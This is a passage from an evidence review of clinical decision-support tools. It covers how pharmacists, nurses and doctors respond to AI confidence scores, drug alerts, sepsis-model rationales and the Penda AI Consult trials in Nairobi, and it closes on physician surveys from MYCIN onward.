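A trial with pharmacists shows the drawbacks more clearly. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to check photographs of filled prescriptions against a reference image. Each pharmacist did half the checks with AI advice, which was wrong 21% of the time. For 15 pharmacists, the advice included a chart of the probabilities behind it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

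| | AI advice alone | AI advice with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drugs caught, out of 360 | 326 | 342 |
| Correct drugs needlessly rejected, out of 1,140 | 52 | 86 |
| All decisions right | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the probabilities protected pharmacists from error when the AI approved a wrong drug. Pharmacists made the right decision in 83.3% of these cases with the probabilities and 76.7% without them. But each group made only 30 such decisions, so the difference is just two decisions. Most of the additional wrong drugs that pharmacists caught with the probabilities were ones the AI had correctly flagged.

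The probabilities led to 16 more errors being caught and 34 more needless rejections. That trade-off may be worthwhile, because a needless rejection leads to a second check, while a missed error sends a patient home with the wrong drug. It would be much worse in a real pharmacy, where errors are rarer. Wrong drugs appeared in 24% of the trials, but the paper cites a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. At that rate, the same behaviour would produce dozens of needless rejections for each extra error caught.

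Two smaller studies suggest that clinicians respond to confidence scores but do not always benefit from them. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 professionals viewed breast ultrasound images, and they agreed with the AI less and took longer when its confidence was low. High AI confidence raised their trust but slightly lowered their accuracy. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts saw uncertainty scores while classifying blood cells, but still agreed with the model in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong.

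### When the confidence score is wrong

All these signals depend on calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the tool is right. About nine in ten of the answers a well-calibrated tool gives with 90% confidence are correct. Developers can check a classifier's calibration on past cases and adjust its scores, but a language model may simply generate a number when asked for its confidence.

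*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) found that the models' confidence ratings barely tracked how confident dermatologists were about the same photographs. On average, the models rated their confidence in their leading diagnosis at between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5. The correlation with dermatologists' confidence was highest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.18, and below 0.1 for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. This is not a direct test of calibration, because a case that is hard for a dermatologist can be easy for a model. But a clinic that sent specialists only the cases in which the model had low confidence would miss many that the specialists themselves found doubtful.

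Calibration matters even more if the tool uses its confidence to decide whether to show advice. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes that a model should show its advice only when its confidence is high enough, so that clinicians have fewer suggestions to check and can rely on them more. This would remove much of the wrong advice if the model were well calibrated, but if it were overconfident, the wrong advice that remained would look more trustworthy than before. Clinicians might also take a lack of advice to mean that the tool had found nothing wrong, which would replace some errors of following bad advice with errors of omission.

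## Alert fatigue: what trials and override records show about giving reasons

Most of the experiments described so far test whether clinicians follow a tool too readily. With rule-based alerts about drugs, questionable orders and overdue care, the more common problem is that clinicians stop paying attention. Including a reason in the alert might restore some of that attention or just add more text to click past.

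### How fatigue develops

Most alerts depend on only a few facts about the patient, so they often appear when they are useless. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a weight-loss alert during a cardiac resuscitation and a cholesterol-screening alert for a hospice patient. Clinicians must still respond to such alerts, if only with a click. Alerts can also come at a bad time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one clinician describes opening a chart for a specific purpose and being prompted to update the patient's resuscitation status, which was not a priority at that moment.

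In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for alert fatigue: overload, in which clinicians receive more alerts than they can sort through, many of them uninformative, and desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. The researchers used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year, and accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

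The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference to acceptance. But for each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Clinicians did not become less responsive to six newly introduced reminders over time, which is evidence against desensitisation.

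Part of the 30% drop may be arithmetic. If a clinician has time to act on the same number of reminders at every visit, going from three reminders to four cuts the share she accepts by 25%. Overload also doesn't easily explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. Still, more than a quarter of the reminders and almost a third of the drug alerts were repeats, so a hospital could remove many alerts by not repeating them. Adding a rationale leaves the number of alerts unchanged and gives clinicians more to read in each one.

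### How many overrides are mistakes

Ancker and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts.

Some researchers have also judged whether the overrides were justified. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, where the system already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians overrode about 60% of the alerts. In a sample of 496 overrides, the researchers considered 68.2% appropriate. The remaining overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure or damage to the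 heart.

The result was very different for alerts about drugs that are risky for patients with poor kidney function. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of these alerts, and only 29.4% of 289 sampled overrides were appropriate. In most of the appropriate cases, the patient's kidney function had dipped only temporarily or was fluctuating around the drug's limit.

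If both samples were typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about 19% of the interaction alerts and 55% of the kidney alerts, a much wider gap than the one between the override rates. But the samples may not be typical. The interaction study took its overrides from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, who may have been less careful than their colleagues.

Acceptance can be misleading too. Many physicians changed an order after an alert but prescribed the same thing again within 48 hours, so the 2022 study *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counted those alerts as overridden. A hospital that looked only at the first response would have recorded them as successes.

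A good rationale could therefore lower the override rate by persuading a doctor to take a kidney warning seriously. It could also help her see quickly that a warning does not apply to her patient, which would leave the rate unchanged or raise it.

### Explaining the alert or explaining the override

An alert can include the reason for its advice, for instance by citing the guideline behind it, which gives the clinician something to judge the alert by. Requiring the clinician to type a reason for an override, or choose one from a list, mainly makes the alert harder to ignore.

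Four reviews bear on whether it helps to give clinicians reasons or to require reasons from them. Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas (2005), in *Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems*, checked 70 trials for 15 features. Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues (2013), in *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems*, checked 162 trials for 23 features. Kwan, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, checked 122 trials for 18 features of the tools. These three reviews all looked at whether the tool supplied reasoning, evidence or other supporting information, and whether clinicians had to record a reason for not following its advice. They compared trials of tools that had a feature with trials of other tools that lacked it.

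*A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) collected 66 studies that directly compared decision support with and without a particular feature. The studies covered 14 such comparisons, including more versus less evidence-based advice and requiring versus not requiring users to respond to it.

| Review | Tool gives reasons or evidence | Clinician must respond or give a reason |
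|---|---|---|
| Kawamoto and colleagues | Not an independent predictor of success | Success rate 41 points higher |
| Roshanov and colleagues | No clear association after adjustment | Odds of success 11 times as high |
| Van de Velde and colleagues | Adherence 5.0 points higher, low certainty | Adherence 0.1 points higher, low certainty |
| Kwan and colleagues | Improvement 1.1 points smaller, not significant | Improvement 4.8 points larger |

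None of the reviews shows a clear benefit from giving reasons. Kawamoto and colleagues also looked at direct comparisons and found that adding citations to the recommendations changed little. In the data that Roshanov and colleagues analysed, 56% of successful tools presented their reasoning, compared with 43% of unsuccessful ones, but that difference could be due to chance and faded after adjustment for other features. In Kwan's review, the confidence interval for the effect of supporting information runs from 4.7 points less improvement to 2.5 points more. Van de Velde and colleagues reported a more favourable result, but it rests on two studies, with odds ratios ranging from 1.0 (no effect) to 3.5.

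These reviews could have missed a real benefit, because most of the trials measured success by whether clinicians followed the tool's recommendation. If a rationale helped a doctor recognise that an alert did not apply to her patient, her correct override would count as a failure. The trials also mostly tested reminders and prescribing rules, so they provide little evidence about sepsis prediction alerts or warnings from language models.

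The reviews provide some evidence on whether to show a rationale automatically or only on request. Van de Velde and colleagues found that adherence was 22.2 points higher when advice appeared automatically than when clinicians had to ask for it. In one of Kawamoto's comparisons, 75% of the automatic tools succeeded and none of the on-demand ones did. If clinicians treat explanations the same way, few would open one hidden behind a link. But the radiologists in the mammography pilot usually opened the heat map, so this may depend on how useful clinicians expect the explanation to be.

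### Requiring a reason for an override

Tools that made clinicians justify an override had much higher odds of success (adjusted odds ratio 11.2, confidence interval 2 to 64), but the evidence is thinner than that ratio suggests. Roshanov's percentages imply that only about 22 of the 162 tools had this requirement, of which 20 succeeded and two failed. If two of those successes had been failures, the unadjusted odds ratio would have fallen from 8.9 to 4.0.

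Kwan's estimate of 4.8 points is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.1 to 9.6. Testing 18 features at the usual threshold will produce about one significant result by chance, and the requirement to give a written reason was not in the final model that considered several features together. Kawamoto and colleagues did find support for the requirement in direct experiments. The later direct comparisons that Van de Velde and colleagues collected found almost no effect, but they covered any compulsory response, which could be less demanding than a written reason.

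The main problem with the three reviews that compare trials is that nobody randomized the alerts' features. Hospitals are more likely to demand a reason for overriding an alert when the warning is serious, and doctors might have heeded a serious warning anyway. The same alert may also interrupt the doctor's work and offer a button that makes the recommended change, so comparing trials cannot easily separate these effects. Statistical adjustment helps only if researchers recorded the other features and there are enough trials to tell their effects apart.

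Reviews disagree about which features make decision-support tools effective. Kawamoto and colleagues found that tools built into the charting or ordering system had a success rate 37 percentage points higher than other tools. Roshanov and colleagues found that such tools had about a third of the odds of success, and suggested that other alerts in those systems might be overwhelming clinicians. In Kwan's review, tools that gave patient-specific information did slightly worse than others, but the difference was not significant. Van de Velde and colleagues, however, found that making advice more patient-specific improved adherence by 6.2 points.

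Direct comparisons avoid much of this confounding, but they have other weaknesses. Van de Velde and colleagues considered 43 of the 66 studies they reviewed to be at high risk of bias, often because clinicians in one group were exposed to the other group's version or because the groups differed from the start. Their main estimate for compulsory responses came from a single study.

Requiring a reason can also deter prescribers so strongly that it delays treatment patients need. Roshanov and colleagues describe a randomized trial of an alert about warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a combination like the one in the earlier example. Prescribers could override the alert on screen only by entering a particular kind of pneumonia as the reason and confirming that the patient still had it. Otherwise, they had to contact the pharmacist. Prescribers who saw the alert abandoned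 the order 57% of the time, compared with 13% in a control group whose pharmacists phoned to recommend stopping it. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

This trial tested the effect of making advice harder to reject more than the effect of explaining it. The forced-reflection designs in the previous section instead added effort before people could accept advice. Roshanov and colleagues point out that a clinician in a hurry may follow a bad alert just to avoid writing a reason. A hospital therefore has good grounds to require reasons only for overriding alerts that are usually right and concern serious harm.

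### An experiment that randomized the explanation

In *The influence of types of decision support on physicians' decision making*, Sox, Doctor and colleagues tested explanatory information directly, though in a mailed vignette study rather than a live alert. American paediatricians read about an infant who had a 30% chance of whooping cough before a test came back negative. The correct estimate after the test was 18%. The researchers randomly assigned some paediatricians to receive the test's sensitivity (how often it detects the disease) and specificity (how often it correctly rules it out). Others also received definitions of these terms.

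| Information provided | Average estimate | Estimated exactly 50% | Within 5 points of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 17% | 13% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 41% | 38% | 20% |
| Sensitivity and specificity, with definitions | 45% | 41% | 19% |

The fullest explanation made the average estimate significantly worse. With either kind of information, a few more paediatricians got close to the right answer and many more answered 50%, but the gains in near-correct answers fell just short of significance. Overall, two thirds of the 635 respondents thought whooping cough was more likely after the negative test than before it.

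The information was correct and relevant, but the paediatricians still had to combine it with the 30% starting chance to get an answer. This fits the argument that a rationale helps when it makes checking an answer easier than working it out. It also suggests that definitions and background facts are poor additions to an alert if the clinician still has to work out the answer herself. An alert that stated the result might have helped more, though the study did not test one.

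### Using explanations to rewrite the rules

Explanations can also reduce alert fatigue without appearing in the alert. Liu and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center used explanations to learn when clinicians rejected alerts, so that the people who maintain the alert rules could stop those alerts from appearing in the wrong situations.

Researchers studied 139 alerts that appeared almost three million times in 2019 and 2020. Clinicians accepted them 12.3% of the time. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a clinician would accept an alert, using 2,689 items of information such as the patient's diagnoses and age. They then used explanation software to turn the model's patterns into if-then rules. One rule showed that clinicians were unlikely to accept a warning about anti-inflammatory drugs in pregnancy if the patient was on the postpartum ward. Someone reviewing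 the alert could see that these patients had already given birth and exclude that ward from it.

The software produced 1,727 suggestions that passed the researchers' statistical thresholds. Of these, 76 fully or partly matched changes the hospital had already made, and staff identified another 20 as clinically correct in interviews. Together, these 96 suggestions could have eliminated 278,807 alerts, or 9.3% of the total. The researchers estimated this reduction from past records and did not measure it after changing the rules.

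Two types of alert account for about 92% of the alerts that the suggestions would have removed. One prompted staff to confirm that a patient in transit had reached the assigned bed, and the other flagged incomplete decisions about a patient's home medications at admission. The bed alert could have appeared about a third less often, which would have saved many clicks, but confirming a patient's arrival has little to do with clinical judgement.

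The 76 matches show that the method finds changes experts consider worthwhile, but also that the hospital could find them without it. The method may find such changes sooner, since the hospital made one of the matching changes in March 2023, more than two years after the period the data covered.

Some other suggestions would have been dangerous. For example, staff in one behavioural health department seldom accepted an alert about patients who had screened positive for suicidal thoughts, so the software suggested not showing it to them. The clinicians the researchers consulted rejected this and thought the pattern pointed to a need for training. Because the suggestion was a readable rule, a person could catch the mistake before it affected patients.

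A filter that suppresses alerts automatically can reduce their number further, but it leaves less opportunity for this kind of check. Liu and colleagues report that an earlier model of theirs could have suppressed 54.1% of medication alerts in a test, while missing 430 alerts that clinicians had accepted, or 0.9% of all acceptances. This calculation treats every override as correct. If clinicians wrongly override most warnings of a certain kind, as they apparently did with the kidney alerts, a model trained on their behaviour will learn to hide those warnings. A hospital would need experts to review a sample of the suppressed alerts, including ones that clinicians would probably have dismissed.

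*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes three measures as feasible in single-site studies: filtering alerts with machine learning, grading them by severity, and requiring clinicians to give a reason for overriding severe ones. A filter may not work as well at another hospital, where the alerts and staff habits are different.

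Clinicians' reasons for overriding alerts could be useful even if writing them down does not improve the decision at the time. In *Why do users override alerts?* (2024), Liu, McCoy and colleagues used a language model to summarise clinicians' comments so that staff could improve the alerts. A comment such as "patient has already stopped this drug" would reveal an error in the medication list that a record of the click alone would miss. But clinicians have little reason to write useful comments if nobody reads them, and if comments are compulsory, they may mostly enter whatever is quickest to type.

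## What clinicians do with displayed reasons in live systems

A drug alert usually follows one simple rule, so its reason fits on a line. Tools that predict sepsis or review a whole consultation use far more information, and several now display reasons to clinicians who are treating real patients. The main studies of these tools compare care with the whole tool to care without it, either by other clinicians or in an earlier period. None compares the tool with and without its reasons. The studies can therefore show whether a package of predictions, displays, training and new routines helped, but they offer only indirect evidence about the reasons, mostly how often clinicians responded, whether they followed the advice, and what they told interviewers.

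### TREWS and its starred measurements

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a statistical model for detecting sepsis. After an alert, the doctor opens a page in the health record and either confirms that the patient has sepsis, dismisses the alert, or pauses it until more information arrives. The page lists the measurements the model used, with a star beside the most important ones.

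To choose the stars, the software replaces each measurement in turn with the population average and calculates how much the predicted risk changes. This method can miss measurements that carry overlapping information. If low blood pressure and high lactate are each enough to raise the predicted risk, replacing only one changes little, so neither may get a star.

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 13 physicians and 7 nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at a community hospital. The clinicians had little time to explore features such as the stars. Some were curious about how the model worked, but they did not think understanding its logic in an individual case would change their decision. Some wrongly believed the model checked measurements against fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous sepsis alert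 had done.

Clinicians trusted TREWS mainly because they had seen it work, colleagues recommended it, or they knew how the developers had tested it. Physicians also valued being able to check an alert by examining the patient. After early feedback from staff, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, so that the doctor would have something to verify. This fits the argument that people need an easy way to check an answer, which an examination may provide but a starred measurement usually doesn't.

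Twenty interviews at one hospital can't establish that the stars had no effect. The physicians said alerts made them consider sepsis without swaying their judgement, but people often misjudge what influences them, as the chest X-ray experiment with boxes suggested.

Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts, and clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them. Henry and colleagues cite typical response rates of 6% to 45% for other systems. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from another sepsis tool, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2023. The article also points out that the two tools differ in their training data, what they predict and how much support hospitals gave them, so the gap is not evidence that starred measurements raise response rates.

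Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated and did not confirm it in the other 17,400 or so, so they evidently weren't approving alerts automatically. The figures don't show how many of the unconfirmed alerts were for patients who had sepsis, so we can't tell from them whether clinicians rejected the right alerts.

Adams and colleagues studied patient outcomes with TREWS in 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) summarises their results: patients had lower mortality, less organ failure and shorter stays when a clinician confirmed the alert. The study was not randomized. Clinicians who confirm an alert may be less busy, or their patients may have clearer signs of sepsis, and either could improve outcomes regardless of the display.

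### COMPOSER and the nurses' alert

Boussina and colleagues studied a different sepsis model, COMPOSER, in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health. Its alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient at risk, and it includes the model's "top reasons". The nurse can answer that she does not suspect an infection, that treatment or tests are already under way, or that she will notify a doctor immediately.

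Nurses saw few of these alerts, about 1.65 each per month, which probably helped to prevent alert fatigue. They left only 5.9% unacknowledged and chose to notify a doctor in about 55% of cases. COMPOSER withholds a prediction when a patient's data differ too much from the cases it was trained on, which earlier testing suggested would reduce false alarms considerably.

In the five months after COMPOSER's launch, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 11.4% would have died without it, a difference of about 22 lives. But mortality before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a statistical forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. The forecast is plausible because the five months included winter, when outcomes are worse, and the forecasting model also adjusted for age, illness and crowding. Still, the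 estimate is less reliable than a comparison with patients treated at the same time would be. The fall in mortality was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

Of the patients, 53.4% received the full recommended set of sepsis tests and treatments, compared with an expected 48.4%. Patients also got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. This could be how the alert saved lives, although nurses would be quicker to call a doctor about patients who looked seriously ill.

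The study provides much less evidence about wrong alerts. In earlier testing, only about 20% of COMPOSER's alerts at the chosen threshold were correct. If that held in the two departments, about 47 of the 235 alerts each month were correct, while nurses escalated about 130. At least 80 escalations a month would then have been for patients without sepsis. Calling a doctor is a small burden if the doctor can quickly rule sepsis out, but Boussina and colleagues did not measure unnecessary antibiotics or other effects on these patients. The study therefore estimates some of the benefit of following good advice in the net-gain formula, but not the harm from following bad advice.

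The displayed reasons may have helped nurses decide which alerts to escalate, or given them something specific to tell the doctor. An alert that showed only the risk might have worked just as well.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult to review consultations as they happen. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. At several points in the visit, AI Consult sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a rationale for it and an action to consider.

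Green means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though she can leave her decision unchanged. In one case, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult across 39,849 visits. Penda had assigned the tool effectively at random. The 108 physicians who rated a sample of 5,666 visits did not know which clinicians had it. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among clinicians with the tool.

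| Type of error | First month | Main period, with active coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% lower | 31.8% lower |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% lower | 10.3% lower |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% lower | 16.0% lower |
| Treatment | 4.3% lower | 12.7% lower |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians were often ignoring red alerts, although Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where the tool ran silently. Penda then began tracking each clinician's unresolved alerts, showing clinicians how they ranked against their colleagues, and having respected peers coach them. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

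Clinicians had rationales on screen in both periods, so displaying a reason was not enough to make them act on it. Coaching may not explain the whole improvement, because Penda also made the alerts faster and adjusted their thresholds during the first month. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap.

Ranking clinicians on unresolved alerts gives them a reason to clear the alerts, which they can sometimes do by writing a fuller note. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were longer, at about 600 characters compared with 490. The physician raters judged care from the notes, so better documentation could have made the care look better than it was. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, which Korom and colleagues interpret as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. Part of the drop may instead reflect clinicians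 learning what to write in a note to avoid a red response, although some of that, such as vital signs, is worth recording anyway.

An unresolved alert did not always mean there was an error either. The next table shows how often the raters found an error, by the last colour the tool gave for that part of the visit.

| Last colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
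| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours carry real information, but raters found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits left red for diagnosis. A clinician who dismissed such an alert may have been right. One complained that the tool objected to injected drugs even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting everything. Green is risky in a different way, because a clinician who takes it as approval will miss the errors that remain in a fifth of diagnoses and a third of treatments. (The raters often disagreed with each other about what counted as an error, so these percentages are rough.)

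Visits took a median of 16.4 minutes with AI Consult, compared with 13.0 without it. The extra time includes reading the alerts, revising notes and changing treatment, and the study can't separate them. All 36 clinicians who answered a survey about the tool said it improved their care, but 21 of the 57 in the AI group did not respond. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

### The randomized trial of AI Consult

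*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, independently funded trial of almost the same tool that measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

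Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds ratio of 0.77 favoured the tool, but the confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes no effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Expert reviewers rated the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. The trial therefore replicated the improvement in clinical notes that Korom and colleagues found, but neither study showed a significant improvement in patients' health.

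The trial also gives unusually direct evidence of how clinicians respond to a warning and its reason. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases. At least 521 of these were among the 805 cases in which the officer did not fully follow the advice, since officers followed it fully in only 195.

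Officers in this trial therefore seem to have neglected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, even though each red alert came with a rationale. Penda added no incentives to follow the alerts. The panel may have been too harsh in some cases, since a reviewer reading a record may not know that a patient refused a test or couldn't pay for it. The panel judged only 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate, too few for a good estimate of how well officers resist wrong advice.

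An officer who acts on an alert can sometimes check it immediately by examining the patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinical officer who heard an abnormal sound through her stethoscope and referred an infant to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She says she would have missed the defect without AI Consult. As with TREWS, examining the patient gave far stronger evidence than a written argument could have.

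### How often clinicians open what a tool offers

Clinicians can't benefit from a rationale they never look at, and their use of a tool may fall quickly once its novelty wears off. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study in *Nature Medicine* of SHAKED, a tool built on several language models, in a busy emergency department. Reviewers considered 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, but the share of doctors using the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open it by 28%. At that rate, a doctor who opened it half the time at the start of a shift would open it about 12% of the time six hours later.

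Tiredness during shifts, which Yesil blames for the overall decline, can't fully explain it, because doctors start their next shift rested. A fall over several weeks suggests that they also lost interest or found the tool less useful than they had hoped. They were more likely to use it when a case involved a radiology consultation, so they may have been saving it for harder decisions. A rationale that doctors have to open separately would compete for their time in the same way.

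Clinicians also ignore much of the text they didn't ask for. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a 90-day randomized trial with 284 outpatient clinicians, some of whom had a tool that summarized patients' charts. Clinicians interacted with 14.2% of its 74,474 summaries, and the rate fell from 21.5% in the first month to 10.5% in the third. More than half of users raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations, even though it reduced their reported workload and burnout.

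The 14.2% figure is only a rough guide to how often clinicians would read a tool's reasons, because a chart summary isn't a rationale and a clinician may read one without clicking on it. Readers in the mammography pilot opened heat maps far more often, but they were in a reading study and not under the time pressure of a clinic. Page views are also a limited measure. Clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts on the page that displayed the stars, yet those interviewed said they had little time for such features.

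Whether clinicians check sources matters much more now that OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions with citations, is widely used. Its monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026). The study covered 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who sent the platform 270 million queries. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment.

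Clinicians often asked about subjects outside their specialty. A good answer helps them most there, but they are also less able to tell whether a cited passage supports it. Physicians in the CORA study sometimes misjudged this. Anupam Jena, one of the Harvard researchers, says little is known about how this use affects patients, and their study did not try to measure it.

### What it would take to test the reasons

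Most studies of clinicians working with AI compare their performance with and without the tool. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, of which 86 made that comparison. Only four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions and planning measured patients' clinical outcomes. Of the 53 studies that included explanations or signals of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits and 22 found that some formats added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance, so at least seven reported both.

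AI Consult would suit a direct test because the model already returns the colour, the rationale and the suggested action separately. Penda could randomize officers to see all three or only the colour and the action. Treatment failure would be a poor main outcome, since almost 10,000 patients were too few to detect a modest effect of the whole tool. Compliance with the alerts would be easier to measure. Detecting a rise in full compliance from 19.5% to 25% would take about 900 reviewed alerts in each group by the usual formula, or about 1,340 with the allowance for differences between officers that Agweyu and colleagues used to plan their trial.

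Greater compliance would be good only if officers still rejected the bad alerts, which is much harder to establish. About 4% of the red alerts in the trial were unsafe or inappropriate, so a panel would have to review about 2,400 alerts in each group to find 100 bad ones. Researchers can plant as many errors as they need in vignette experiments, but hospitals can't plant errors in alerts about real patients.

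## Surveys and interviews: what clinicians say they want and whether it builds trust

Since 1980, researchers have been asking clinicians whether they want to see a tool's reasons, and clinicians usually say yes. Asking them is far easier than running a randomized trial in a working hospital to test the effect of showing reasons. The answers help designers learn what people find useful or confusing, but they are weaker evidence about whether seeing the reasons improves decisions.

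### MYCIN and the 1981 survey

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a rule-based program to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. It asked questions about the patient one at a time. A doctor could type WHY to learn the purpose of a question, or HOW to see how the program had reached an earlier conclusion.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a session in which MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and MYCIN prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established the organism's shape, its staining result and its ability to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, these facts are strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) for a particular family of bacteria. When the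 doctor types WHY again, MYCIN prints that knowing the family will help to identify the organism. When she asks HOW it got the staining result, it prints that she supplied it in answer to question 11.

These rationales were faithful because MYCIN printed the rules it was using, but they did not explain why a rule was true. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes this as a serious weakness for teaching, since a student new to a rule could see that the program applied it but not why the conclusion followed.

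MYCIN's WHY command grew out of a debugging aid that displayed the current rule in programming code. The developers realised that an English version would also help doctors, and came to believe that doctors would not accept a program without explanations. They acknowledged in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they had relied on intuition and could not prove this without a controlled study in a clinic. MYCIN never reached routine care. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour, and doctors would have had to retype laboratory results that other hospital computers already held. The developers expected doctors to reject the program because of these inconveniences, however good its explanations were.

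*An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) reports a survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were Stanford faculty or affiliated doctors who had not. The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2. The table shows the three highest-rated statements and the two about accuracy.

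| A consultation program should … | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | +1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | +1.14 |
| show an understanding of its own medical knowledge | +0.99 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. The survey doesn't really support this. Both statements about accuracy were about perfection, which a sensible doctor would not expect of any consultant, and none was about being right as often as a specialist. The physicians rated each statement separately, so they never had to choose between a more accurate program and one that explained itself better. Nearly half also had no experience with computers.

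A recent survey that offered more realistic alternatives produced a different ranking. For *Towards HCXAI* (2026), Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected questionnaires from 41. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias both ranked above explainability as influences on trust. Participants still consistently asked for explanations, so both surveys show that clinicians want them, but the results differ on whether explanations matter most.

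### Whether explanations raise trust

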